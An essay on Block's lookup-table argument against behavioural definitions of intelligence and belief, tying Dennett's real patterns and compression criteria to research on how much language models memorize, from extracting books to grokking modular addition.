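Dennett wanted to put a limit of this kind into the definition of intelligence. He was the respondent to an earlier version of Block's paper in Cincinnati in 1978, and Block credits him with proposing that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Such an explosion occurs if, for example, each extra step in a task multiplies the computing required by ten. The artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described avoiding it as the task of intelligence.

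Block replies that "averts" could mean two things. If a system only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion until after the test, his machine, or some variant of it, may qualify. If it has to use methods that never explode, people may not qualify. Many artificial intelligence programs use methods that would explode on long enough tasks, and succeed because the tasks they face are short. Human thought may work the same way.

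Shieber's version of the amendment largely escapes this dilemma. He limits storage instead of search, because a tree is easy to search and the problem is its size. He requires a system to handle longer conversations than a table of its own size could cover. Suppose a human brain stores 10^15 bits. A table of that size could cover only about fifty characters, or ten words. Anyone who can talk sensibly for a minute about whatever comes up does far better, even if their methods would eventually lead to a combinatorial explosion. Block's machine fails the requirement even in a universe with unlimited storage, because each extra character of conversation doubles the size of its table.

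Block also objected that the amendment was ad hoc, made only to exclude his example. Shieber answers that the amendment states precisely what seemed wrong with the machine, which is that it had memorized its replies.

This defence succeeds only by changing the definition. Two systems could reply identically in every possible hour-long conversation, and the amended definition might still count only the one with less storage as intelligent. Block says, correctly, that anyone who accepts the amendment has accepted psychologism. The concession is small, because the definition restricts nothing about a system's workings except how much it may store.

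Block used the machine that simulates a philosopher's body to argue that even this restriction would not be enough. The machine starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle, then calculates how light from the screen will affect the philosopher's typing fingers. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so a second hour of conversation takes no more storage than the first, and there is no combinatorial explosion. If the machine is unintelligent, as Block suspects, the amended definition is still wrong.

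Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that his claims about these simulators were too strong. A defender of the amendment can reasonably accept that the simulator is intelligent, since it works out its replies from a detailed model of an intelligent person.

Dennett made a similar point about belief in "True Believers". He said that for interesting and versatile systems the predictive criterion "puts a severe constraint" on what a genuine believer is like inside, though he admitted that it looks shallow. Shieber's figures suggest how severe the constraint is in practice. If an observer can predict a system's side of an hour's conversation from its beliefs, whatever the other person says, the system must be able to produce replies without storing each one.

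But that constraint depends on how much a physical object can store. In a universe that allowed more storage, a lookup table could be predictable in the same way, and it would then have beliefs under Dennett's definition, unless the demand for the *best* prediction somehow excludes it. If Dennett adds the storage limit to his definition, he excludes the table, but belief then requires more than predictability.

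### Turning a mind into a table

McDermott defends the behavioural criterion more boldly by arguing that the table might be intelligent. He first objects to how Block's programmers make the table. If a hidden actor answered the judge in the character of Aunt Bertha, that would obviously be cheating. If a vast crowd of actors instead each recorded a reply to one possible next remark, and the computer played the recording that fit, McDermott thinks the judge would still be talking to the actors, with a short delay. Recording replies for two remarks ahead, and eventually for a whole hour, would only make the delay longer.

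Block would say that something else has changed, because his programmers never receive any signal from the judge. McDermott also allows that the table might arise by accident, and then there would be no actors to object to.

He then describes how to make the table without actors. He assumes that a computer program could model a human mind, leaving aside conscious experience, since there would otherwise be little point in discussing Turing's test. The procedure is as follows:

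1. Start with a program that models Aunt Bertha. It reads a remark, works out a reply from what it knows, updates its knowledge and waits for the next remark.
2. Replace the general instruction for reacting to a remark with a separate branch for each possible remark.
3. Within each branch, the remark is now fixed. Work out the reply in advance, and store it in place of the instructions for working it out.
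4. Do the same for every possible second remark within each branch, and continue until the hour is used up.

Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a computer, make similar changes on a small scale to speed programs up. None of the steps changes the program's replies. If the original was intelligent, McDermott finds no plausible point at which it stops being so, and he concludes that we can't simply dismiss the idea that the table is intelligent too.

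The program's knowledge changes form along the way. At first it contains a record that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, which it uses whenever the subject comes up. By the end the record has gone, and the name "Herb" appears separately in an enormous number of stored replies. McDermott is content with this. The list of behaviour that goes with a belief is finite here, whereas a traditional complaint about behaviourism was that nobody could finish such a list.

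The same procedure would turn a program for long multiplication into a multiplication table, but all the multiplying would happen while the programmer was making the table. Similarly, step 3 requires someone to run the model of Aunt Bertha on every possible remark. If running the model amounts to thinking, the thinking happens then, and the table records its results. McDermott disqualifies a recording made by actors, so it is hard to see why he should accept the table.

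Nor does it help that no single step destroys the program's intelligence. Each step removes some of the processing, so intelligence could disappear gradually.

McDermott is more convincing when he warns against drawing conclusions from the tree diagram. One can draw such a tree for any computer that runs for a limited time, including one that reasons about Herb and the weather. The machine needs only about 60,000 bits to keep track of which of the tree's 10^18,000 points it has reached. The tree shows which reply follows each remark, but not whether the machine looks the reply up or works it out. The fact that a system's behaviour can be drawn as a tree is therefore no evidence that the system lacks beliefs.

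If his main argument worked, it would completely save a purely behavioural definition, because the lookup table would no longer be a counterexample. But the argument depends on treating stored results as equivalent to the process that produced them, and Block denies that they are equivalent.

### Looking for a fault in the machine's conversation

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent but gives a different reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that it lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the nature of its internal processes. He concludes that Block's example supports a version of behaviourism. He also endorses Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

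The best outcome for the predictive criterion would be to find something wrong with what Block's machine says, because an observer could then deny it beliefs without asking how it works. This is difficult because Block stipulated that all the machine's replies are sensible.

A defender of behavioural criteria can look for faults outside the hour of the test. The machine can't reply once the hour is over. If it starts afresh with each judge, it can't remember the last one, and if it stores only one reply at each point, two judges who type the same remarks will get identical conversations. McDermott noted that judges might expose the table by comparing their conversations. The machine also can't look at the desk in front of it and say what is there. An ordinary speaker has none of these limitations, and judges can discover them without opening the machine.

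Block can remove each fault by enlarging the table. The table could cover a lifetime of conversations with every judge, and in his robot version it could cover everything a person might see or hear. None of this would make the machine any more capable of thought. After enough additions, the machine would differ from a person only in conversations too long for any person to have. To count that difference against the machine, Ben-Yami would have to appeal to what people could do with unlimited time and memory, and Block has already argued that such an appeal requires a theory of what goes on inside people.

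Ben-Yami's reply therefore doesn't save a behavioural definition of belief unless he can find a fault that no larger table would correct. The reply is much stronger as a claim about machines that somebody could build. By Shieber's calculation, a judge free to raise any subject could expose a real lookup table by talking to it for less than half a minute.

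## Does a compression requirement exclude lookup tables?

Under Dennett's definition, a system has the beliefs that appear in the best prediction of its behaviour, and one thing that can make a prediction better is being shorter. We could therefore try to exclude Block's machine, even in a universe with room for it, by requiring that attributing beliefs to a system predict its behaviour in far fewer bits than a case-by-case record of what it does. This is the *compression requirement*. A lookup table passes, even though it is itself a case-by-case record, unless the requirement applies to the table's own workings as well as to its behaviour.

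### Dots, bars and exceptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) took a middle position on whether beliefs really exist. He compared them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists use all the time. He contrasted these with a useless abstract point, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost.

In "Real Patterns", Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots each, in ten rows of ninety, to explain what makes a pattern real. Every row began as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which made five black squares in each frame. His program then changed some of the dots at random. One frame is almost perfect, two have 25 per cent noise, and one has so much noise that nobody can see the squares.

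Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames. They can always send the *bit map*, which gives the colour of every dot in order and takes 900 bits, whether or not the frame has a pattern. For the almost perfect frame, it is shorter to send the rule about ten black and ten white dots, followed by a list of the dots that break it. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so if the rule takes 60 bits and nine dots break it, the message takes 150 bits.

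When a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing 225 exceptions in this way would take 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. A more efficient code can list them in about 730 bits, so using the rule still shortens the message. When half the dots are wrong, no code helps, and sending the rule only makes the message longer. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a similar test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six chequered images of 65 kilobytes each. As the noise increased, the compressed files grew from 1 kilobyte to 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65.

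Dennett took his standard from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if the smallest algorithm that can specify it to a computer has about as many bits as the series itself. If a much shorter algorithm exists, the series has a pattern. The *description length* of something is the number of bits needed to specify it in a fixed language, and its *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Patterns are rare by this standard because there are far fewer short programs than possible series. Fewer than one in 500 of all possible 900-dot frames has a description at least ten bits shorter than its bit map.

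A series can also have a pattern that nobody notices. The "random" numbers that most computers supply look patternless, but a small subroutine generates them and can reproduce the same series. Dennett therefore counts a pattern as real if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

One could try to cheat by naming the six frames A to F and sending a single letter. Dennett answers that a description has to belong to a system that could describe any possible frame, and such a system would need names up to 900 bits long. For the same reason, an observer can't count a woman's name as a compressed description of everything she does.

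People often don't need an exact copy. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects it to be wrong quite often. Brown has found regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. If both allow for their errors when they choose their odds, both get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can work out more bets. Dennett concludes there may be no grounds for calling one right and the other wrong. Predicting people from their beliefs involves the same trade-off, since a description of their beliefs is very compact but the predictions are sometimes wrong.

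### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's larger example uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stay as it was if exactly two are on, and be off otherwise. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every future state of the grid perfectly.

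Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and another group, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. Predicting in terms of gliders and eaters takes much less work than calculating every cell, but it is riskier because stray debris can break them. One could in principle build a universal Turing machine, a simple kind of computer that can run any program, from such parts. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10^13 cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across at one millimetre per cell.

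Such a machine could play chess against itself. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or by following the machine's symbols one operation at a time. Working out White's best move and assuming that the machine will choose it would be far quicker. The observer also needs a key that pairs arrangements of cells with chess moves, and the prediction will fail if the program plays badly. But this method saves an enormous amount of calculation, and Dennett thinks people save just as much when they predict that someone will duck to avoid a brick.

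Suppose a much larger grid contains a chess lookup table, and its gliders only fetch a stored move for each position. If the stored moves are the ones the program would have chosen, an observer who works out White's best move will predict both machines equally well, with errors in the same positions.

### What has to be short

Whether the compression requirement excludes the chess table depends on what has to have a short description. It could be any of these:

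- a record of behaviour, such as the moves in a hundred games;
- the input-output function, which covers what the machine would do in every possible position;
- the mechanism that produces the moves.

Dennett's examples don't settle this. His frames are records of data, while the Game of Life grid includes the machine's interior. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) says that he treats a simple high-level model as a compressed version of a system's fine-grained behaviour, and argues that data scientists' practice undermines this interpretation. The chess description is not a compressed copy of the grid, because nobody could recover the cells from the moves.

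If the requirement applies to records or to the input-output function, it can't tell a table from a reasoner. The argument is short:

1. Suppose a table *T* and a reasoner *R* have the same input-output function *f*.
2. Let *K*(*f*) be the length of the shortest program that computes *f*. This number depends only on *f*, so it is the same for *T* and *R*.
3. A belief description that predicts *R*'s outputs also predicts *T*'s, with the same number of bits and the same errors.
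4. Any criterion that takes only *f* into account must therefore give *T* and *R* the same verdict.

Records of the answers can't distinguish the two systems, because both produce the same record when asked the same questions. A more elaborate criterion would also give the same result for both, whether it penalizes errors more heavily or compares the belief description with a simpler rule, as Bennett's unity condition does. An observer could time the answers, but a programmer can make the timing match by storing a delay with each one.

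If a table imitates a reasoner perfectly, its behaviour has a description no longer than the reasoner's own program. Suppose a human brain stores 10^15 bits, as in Shieber's calculation, and Block's machine always answers as one particular person would. The machine's tree has about 10^750 branches, but describing all its replies takes only about 10^15 bits, plus a program that simulates the brain.

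A compression requirement would almost certainly exclude a lookup table whose replies the programmers chose by rolling dice, because those replies would have no description much shorter than the table. But the predictive criterion would already exclude that machine, because nobody could predict its replies by attributing beliefs to it.

Dennett would probably accept this result, because he was willing to ignore how a pattern arises. He made a second set of frames by scattering dots most thickly around five centres, then repeatedly choosing a small window three dots high and giving all its dots the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although nothing in the process specified an edge. Up close, the edges are more often a dot out of place than those in the first set. He argued that it can still be rational to ignore this difference and describe both sets as the same bars.

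The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed with Dennett, holding that beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Fodor could therefore reject the table after looking inside it. For Dennett, the pattern of belief is visible in behaviour, and the table and the reasoner behave the same way.

### Addition modulo 113

The argument is easier to check with a function small enough to write out in full, such as addition modulo 113. This function adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Researchers have trained small neural networks on this task.

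There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Each answer takes seven bits, since six bits can distinguish only 64 numbers. A complete table of answers takes 12,769 × 7 = 89,383 bits, while a program that adds the numbers and subtracts 113 when necessary takes a few hundred bits.

If the table and the program are placed in separate boxes, each with a keypad and a screen, both boxes answer every possible question correctly, so questioning cannot reveal which one holds the table. An observer can predict all 12,769 answers from either box by assuming that it adds modulo 113, so both boxes pass a compression requirement applied to behaviour.

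Applying the compression requirement to the mechanism would not exclude the lookup table. The table is longer than the program, but it also has a short description: "For every *a* from 0 to 112 and every *b* from 0 to 112, write down *a* + *b* modulo 113." That is another program of a few hundred bits, and running it fills in the whole table. By Chaitin's definition, the filled table is very far from random.

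| What has to be compact | Box that adds | Box with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest description of all its answers | A few hundred bits | A few hundred bits |
| Shortest description of its contents | A few hundred bits | A few hundred bits |
| Storage its contents take up | A few hundred bits | About 89,000 bits |

To exclude the table, the requirement must therefore limit how much the box actually stores, not just the length of the shortest possible description of its contents.

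Almost everything in the table is redundant as information, yet the box uses a separate entry for every question. An engineer can therefore change the entry for 40 + 90 from 17 to 3 without affecting any of the other 12,768 answers. This change adds only about 21 bits to the shortest description of the table, 14 to pick out the entry and seven to give the new answer.

The two boxes behave identically in every possible situation, so a limit on storage is a condition on internal structure. Adopting it therefore means conceding Block's psychologism, as does adopting Dennett's proposed limit on search.

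### How much a tester needs to know

Applying the limit may require knowing very little about the mechanism. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a forum post on the theory of agents, explains how someone who knows only a program's length can show that it is not a lookup table. As in Shieber's argument about conversation, a long enough test would require more entries than a program of that length could hold.

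Suppose the tester knows that a box holds 1,000 bits and asks it 200 addition questions whose answers are spread evenly over the 113 possible results. Even with the most efficient code, storing those answers would take about 1,350 bits. If the box gets them all right, it isn't looking them up in a table. It might still be calculating another function that matches addition on those questions.

The test rules out a complete table, but a box can combine calculation with lookup in many ways:

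- Since *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, a box can store each pair once, which takes 6,441 entries, or about 45,000 bits.
- It can add in the ordinary way and look up only the remainder. There are 225 possible sums, so this takes 1,575 bits.
- It can store one row of 113 numbers, start at place *a* and count along *b* places, going back to the beginning when it reaches the end. The row takes 791 bits.

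By the last case, it is more natural to say that the box adds by counting than that it looks up the answer. A storage limit lets us rank these boxes, but any exact cutoff for lookup tables would be arbitrary. One commenter on the post objected that almost all real programs mix calculation and lookup. The post's author agreed that mixed cases exist, but thought that a program that calculates a remainder before consulting a small table has captured something important about the function.

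The author also said there is little difference between a procedure and a table that covers every possible input. Block would disagree, and comparing the two boxes gives his view some support. To switch to addition modulo 114, an engineer would change a single number in the box that uses a procedure, but would have to replace 6,328 of the 12,769 entries in the box that uses a table, even if the questions stayed the same.

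### Who does the work of interpretation?

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) proposes a test, which doesn't depend on storage, for when a physical system carries out a particular computation. On Millhouse's account, an interpretation has two parts. One pairs states of the physical system with states of an abstract machine, and the other pairs the machine's inputs with things someone could do to the system. What the machine would do in other circumstances must also correspond to what the system would do. If several interpretations satisfy these conditions, the best is the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the one that the shortest program can carry out.

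Millhouse later extended this approach to patterns in general in a 2021 paper, *Really Real Patterns*. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. His example of a spurious pattern is a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which researchers found a signal that correlated with taking another person's perspective. They had scanned the fish to warn other neuroscientists against reading too much into their data. Geometry Matters quotes Millhouse explaining that an interpretation is simple when the physical states that stand for one computational state resemble one another and differ from the states that stand for others.

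To apply this test to the two boxes, we have to choose an abstract machine. The simplest one adds two numbers modulo 113. The interpretation then only has to specify which key stands for which number and how to read the screen. This interpretation is equally short for both boxes, so the lookup table passes the test.

Suppose the adding box first forms the ordinary sum, holds it in a row of switches where an interpreter can read it directly, and then subtracts 113 if necessary. The other box answers 100 + 50 by looking up row 100, column 50 of its table, where it finds 37. It never forms the number 150. An interpreter could still say that this box "holds 150" whenever its row and column numbers add up to 150. But only that sum distinguishes the 75 such places in the table as a group, and the interpreter has to do the addition to find it.

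Even so, the second interpretation might be only a hundred bits longer than the first, because a program for adding two numbers is short. The difference would hardly grow if the table were a million times larger. For a function this simple, Millhouse's test ranks the table only slightly below the adding box.

With a mind, the difference could be huge. In Block's example, the abstract machine could be a detailed psychology of the aunt, in which her beliefs lead to further beliefs and then to replies. If a computer model of her keeps a record of each belief, an interpreter needs only a guide to the records. Block's machine keeps track only of its place in the tree, which is equivalent to the conversation so far, so the interpreter would need a model of the aunt to work out what she would be thinking. The interpretation would then supply all the reasoning that the machine lacks, and it would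 be far from short if the model takes anything like 10^15 bits.

A defender of the table could suggest a much simpler interpretation, on which the machine believes that the nephew is a professor if the reply stored at the current point for "Is your nephew a professor?" is yes. A short program can check this, and similar questions will reveal thousands of other beliefs. This interpretation would miss any beliefs the aunt would lie about, and any reasoning between the question and her answer. But if having beliefs is only being disposed to give certain answers, these omissions don't matter, and the table passes as easily as the model does. Millhouse's test therefore excludes the table only for someone who already thinks that belief involves more inner organization than that.

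### Patterns with and without a mechanism underneath

Philosophers now use Dennett's idea well beyond the study of mind, and in 2026 MIT Press published a book of essays on it. Dennett had planned to write a short response to each chapter but died before he could, according to *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), a University of Arizona interview with Millhouse, a co-editor of the book.

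Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, argues that a fluid is a real pattern in the behaviour of atoms. Physicists can derive the laws of fluids from those of atoms, and use them to predict things that nobody could calculate atom by atom. He tentatively applies this to belief, suggesting that a description in terms of beliefs should not "float free" of what goes on in the brain, because lower-level mechanisms should explain why the description works and why it sometimes fails after brain damage or LSD.

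Block's machine does not obviously violate Wallace's condition. Belief talk predicts its replies because programmers stored the replies that a believer would give, which is a kind of explanation, but one about how the table came to exist. The laws of fluids follow from what the atoms are doing now, whereas the table's entries have no effect on one another. Block also imagined an identical table arising by cosmic accident, and only luck would explain why belief talk predicts that table's replies. Wallace's condition seems to exclude the accidental table, but it excludes the programmers' table only if the explanation has to come from the machine's present workings. Wallace does not discuss either table.

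McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that anyone can separate real patterns from unreal ones. Any set of data divides into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and scientists make use of several at once. In measurements of sea level, for example, they find:

- a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation;
- a difference of some 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, which they attribute to uneven gravity;
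- a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, for which they blame tides, currents and weather.

The bulge is a simple pattern that leaves large errors, while the local patterns are complicated and fit the measurements much more closely. McAllister argues that compactness can't show which patterns correspond to something in the world, and that if any pattern is real, they all are. This would weaken Dennett's case for the reality of beliefs but not affect the comparison between the boxes, because their answers are equally compressible either way.

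McAllister also holds that only a difference between patterns in data can be evidence for a difference between structures in the world. The two boxes give identical answers, so evidence that one adds and the other doesn't has to come from other measurements, such as how much each one stores or what happens when an engineer alters it.

Dennett's defenders can also say that compressibility was never supposed to settle such cases. In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen complains about critics who invent perverse examples that meet the definition of a pattern. She thinks we should use methodological considerations, rather than the bare definition, to admit or exclude particular examples. Someone who agrees with her could accept that the table's replies contain a real pattern and let those who study minds decide whether that pattern amounts to belief. This division of labour is reasonable,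 but anyone who adopts it must give up the claim that a compact prediction is enough for belief.

One could keep that claim by letting the attribution of belief vary with the observer's purpose. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) treats attributing features such as memory to a system as a form of compression that people choose because it predicts well in a particular context. On this view, a person chatting with Block's machine has good reason to attribute beliefs to it, but an engineer about to rewrite one of its entries does not, because the change will leave all the other replies the same.

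## How far language models memorize or compress

Language models are trained on so much human writing that many people suspect they work in roughly the same way as Block's machine, which nobody could build. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose treating this suspicion as a null hypothesis, a default assumption that researchers keep until evidence rules it out. They compare it to Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology that warns against explaining behaviour by sophisticated thought when a reflex or simple conditioning would explain it. For a language model, the simple explanation is that it retrieves stored text.

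This was a serious possibility when they wrote. Neural networks can learn millions of randomly assigned labels, so they can give right answers where there is no principle to discover. In the second part of their introduction, Millière and Buckner describe evidence that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did much worse than reported on contest programming problems missing from its training data. They also discuss GPT-3, an earlier model, which did about as well as a nine-year-old on standard tests of recognizing that someone else has a false belief. Its performance fell sharply when a psychologist made small changes to the tests.

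Even so, they concluded that language models were more than Blockheads, because the models could blend patterns from their training data into new text. In a 2023 experiment, researchers showed GPT-4 the program for a simple text game and asked it to write a game about a different everyday task. It wrote a working program 28 per cent of the time, and 57 per cent if it could see its error messages and try again. Later models can do far more than this.

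Calling a language model a "Blockhead" could mean that it is a complete lookup table, that it stores part of its training text and does badly on other inputs, or that it applies shallow rules to every input. Evidence against one of these possibilities may not count against another.

### Too many contexts for a table

No language model could store a complete lookup table, with an entry for every possible sequence of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different sequences of 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

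Most of those sequences are gibberish, so the table might need entries only for sequences that somebody could plausibly write. Shieber estimates that each character of English adds about one bit, and 20 tokens come to about 80 characters, so a rough count is 2^80, or about 10^24, plausible sequences. Storing the next token for each one takes 16 bits, so the table would need about 2 × 10^25 bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which makes it about a trillion times too small. Current models also accept far more than 20 tokens at once.

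We can therefore tell that no existing language model is a complete table without looking inside one. But the argument doesn't rule out a very shallow program, such as one that ignores everything except the last two tokens and prints whichever token most often followed that pair in its training data. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs, so its table takes 40 billion bits, or five gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. The program still has a response to every one of the 10^94 sequences.

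A model could also store a few million passages exactly and guess on any other input. Researchers have had to measure real models to find out how closely they resemble either of these.

### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures storage in bits, using the fact that the better a model predicts a passage, the fewer bits are needed to compress it. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, arithmetic coding can record that token in about −log2 *p* bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

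However, a passage can become shorter either because the model stored it or because the model learned something general that helps with any passage of the kind. For example, a model that completes "2^100 =" correctly may have seen the answer or calculated it. Morris and colleagues therefore count only the saving beyond what a reference model provides, with the reference model representing general knowledge of the data. They call this saving unintended memorization.

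They first trained small models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits that no rule could predict. As the researchers added sequences, the models stored more, until each reached a limit. A model with 1.86 million parameters stopped at about 6.5 million bits, enough for about 9,200 complete sequences. Across models of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

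Other experiments give lower figures. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), an earlier study that taught models artificial facts found about two bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for its family of small networks.

Even by the highest estimate, a language model can store only a small fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. A token of English contains perhaps four bits of information, so the model could hold about one part in two thousand of its training data. The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and this model is hundreds of times larger, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor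 of ten.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on carefully deduplicated real text. The models memorized individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity, and their predictions of new text started to improve only after that. One explanation is that a model without room for each passage has to store what the passages have in common. With enough data, the models completed training passages word for word no more often than passages they had never seen.

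### Books that models know by heart

Average storage is a poor guide to how much of a particular text a model has memorized, and models reproduce some texts almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, repeating this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least one in a thousand. This is a demanding standard, because a model that gave every token a probability of 90 per cent would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts.

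Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book's first chapter, it could generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

Morris and colleagues object that producing a text doesn't prove that a model has memorized it, because a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost anything. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, answer that researchers can settle this by comparing training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. They show why this comparison is needed using a method that searches for a short prompt that will produce a famous quotation. The method succeeded on a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on something a basketball player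 said in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

For a proper comparison, the researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of the model OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries written later. The table shows how often the model continued a passage exactly when given 50 tokens of it. The figures for later passages are the error rates their statistical test allows.

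| Length of continuation | Training passages | Later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model therefore didn't need to memorize the passages to produce about a quarter of the short continuations it seemed to recall. Long continuations are much better evidence of memorization, but this model rarely produced them.

The researchers also compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Many of the memorized passages would hardly ever appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 is still far more likely than comparable new prose, but someone sending a thousand requests a second would need about seven times the age of the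 universe to obtain it. With 100,000 attempts, one could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

These findings are compatible with those of Morris and colleagues, who measured average web text without duplicates. A famous book probably appears in the training data many times, whole or in quotations.

Developers have also reduced verbatim recall, which shows that language models can work without reproducing long passages exactly. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes much lower rates of such recall than for the company's earlier models. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a model trained with differential privacy, a method that provably limits how much any single example can affect the result. The developers tested about a million training samples and detected no memorization.

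### Predicting a model from a few words

The program that looks only at the last two tokens uses *n*-gram statistics, which are counts of how often short sequences of words occur. If these counts predict a language model's behavior, the model may be shallow even though it has memorized little.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how closely simple statistical rules could match the predictions of a model with 160 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. He wrote 378 rules, each using up to seven of the preceding tokens. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule looks up what usually followed those three words in the training data, another leaves out "tired", and another accepts any word in its place. For each of the model's predictions, he chose the rule that came closest. That rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token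 79 per cent of the time. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, they agreed 68 per cent of the time.

These figures exaggerate how well the rules predict the model, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the prediction it had to match. Specifying one of 378 rules can take more than eight bits, while 16 bits can identify any token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Recording a rule for every prediction therefore takes about half as many bits as recording the predictions themselves, and the rules still get a fifth of them wrong. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the model, not an explanation, because they give no way to tell in advance which rule will apply. A single fixed rule, which uses the longest run of up to seven tokens that occurs in the training data, matched the model 56.7 per cent of the time on the stories.

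*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports a much closer fit by a different measure. The study covered more than 1,400 versions of models with up to 12 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. Three things together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words around it.

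This shows that language models are sensitive to simple statistics, as expected, since those statistics help predict text. It doesn't show that 98 per cent of what a model does is shallow. Much of the variation comes from differences that any competent predictor will capture, such as "the" being more probable than "thermostat" in most sentences. Whether an answer is true may depend on one word, such as "not", whose probability hardly affects the total.

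The same study found that models move away from the shortest sequences as training continues, and that larger models move further. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that the correlation between models' predictions and five-word statistics fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion, though both are tiny by current standards. Nguyen already thought in 2024 that the best models clearly went well beyond rules of this kind, since no such rule could produce a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

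### A network that stops memorizing

Predicting a model's answers from the outside doesn't show how the model produces them. Researchers have worked this out for a very small network and a very simple task. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a single-layer network on addition modulo 113, the function that the two boxes with keypads computed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarizes what they found.

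At first the network memorized. It gave the right answers for the pairs of numbers in its training data but did badly on other pairs. Much later in training, its accuracy on new pairs rose abruptly, a change that researchers call grokking. By then the network had learned a general method, which one can picture as a dial with 113 marks:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The number 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn, and 50 becomes 50/113.
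2. Combine the two angles, using standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. The result is 150/113 of a turn, which is one full turn and 37/113 of another.
3. Compare this position with each possible answer and choose the one that fits best, which is 37.

The network does this with several dials at once, each turning at a different speed, so that the right answer stands out. Nobody programmed the method, and the researchers had to analyse the network's parameters to find it.

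The network changed more gradually than its test results suggested. The parts that do the calculation formed while the network was still using memorized answers, and those answers interfered with them. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after training had removed enough of the memorized answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of change in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. The study found that this network also used trigonometric formulas.

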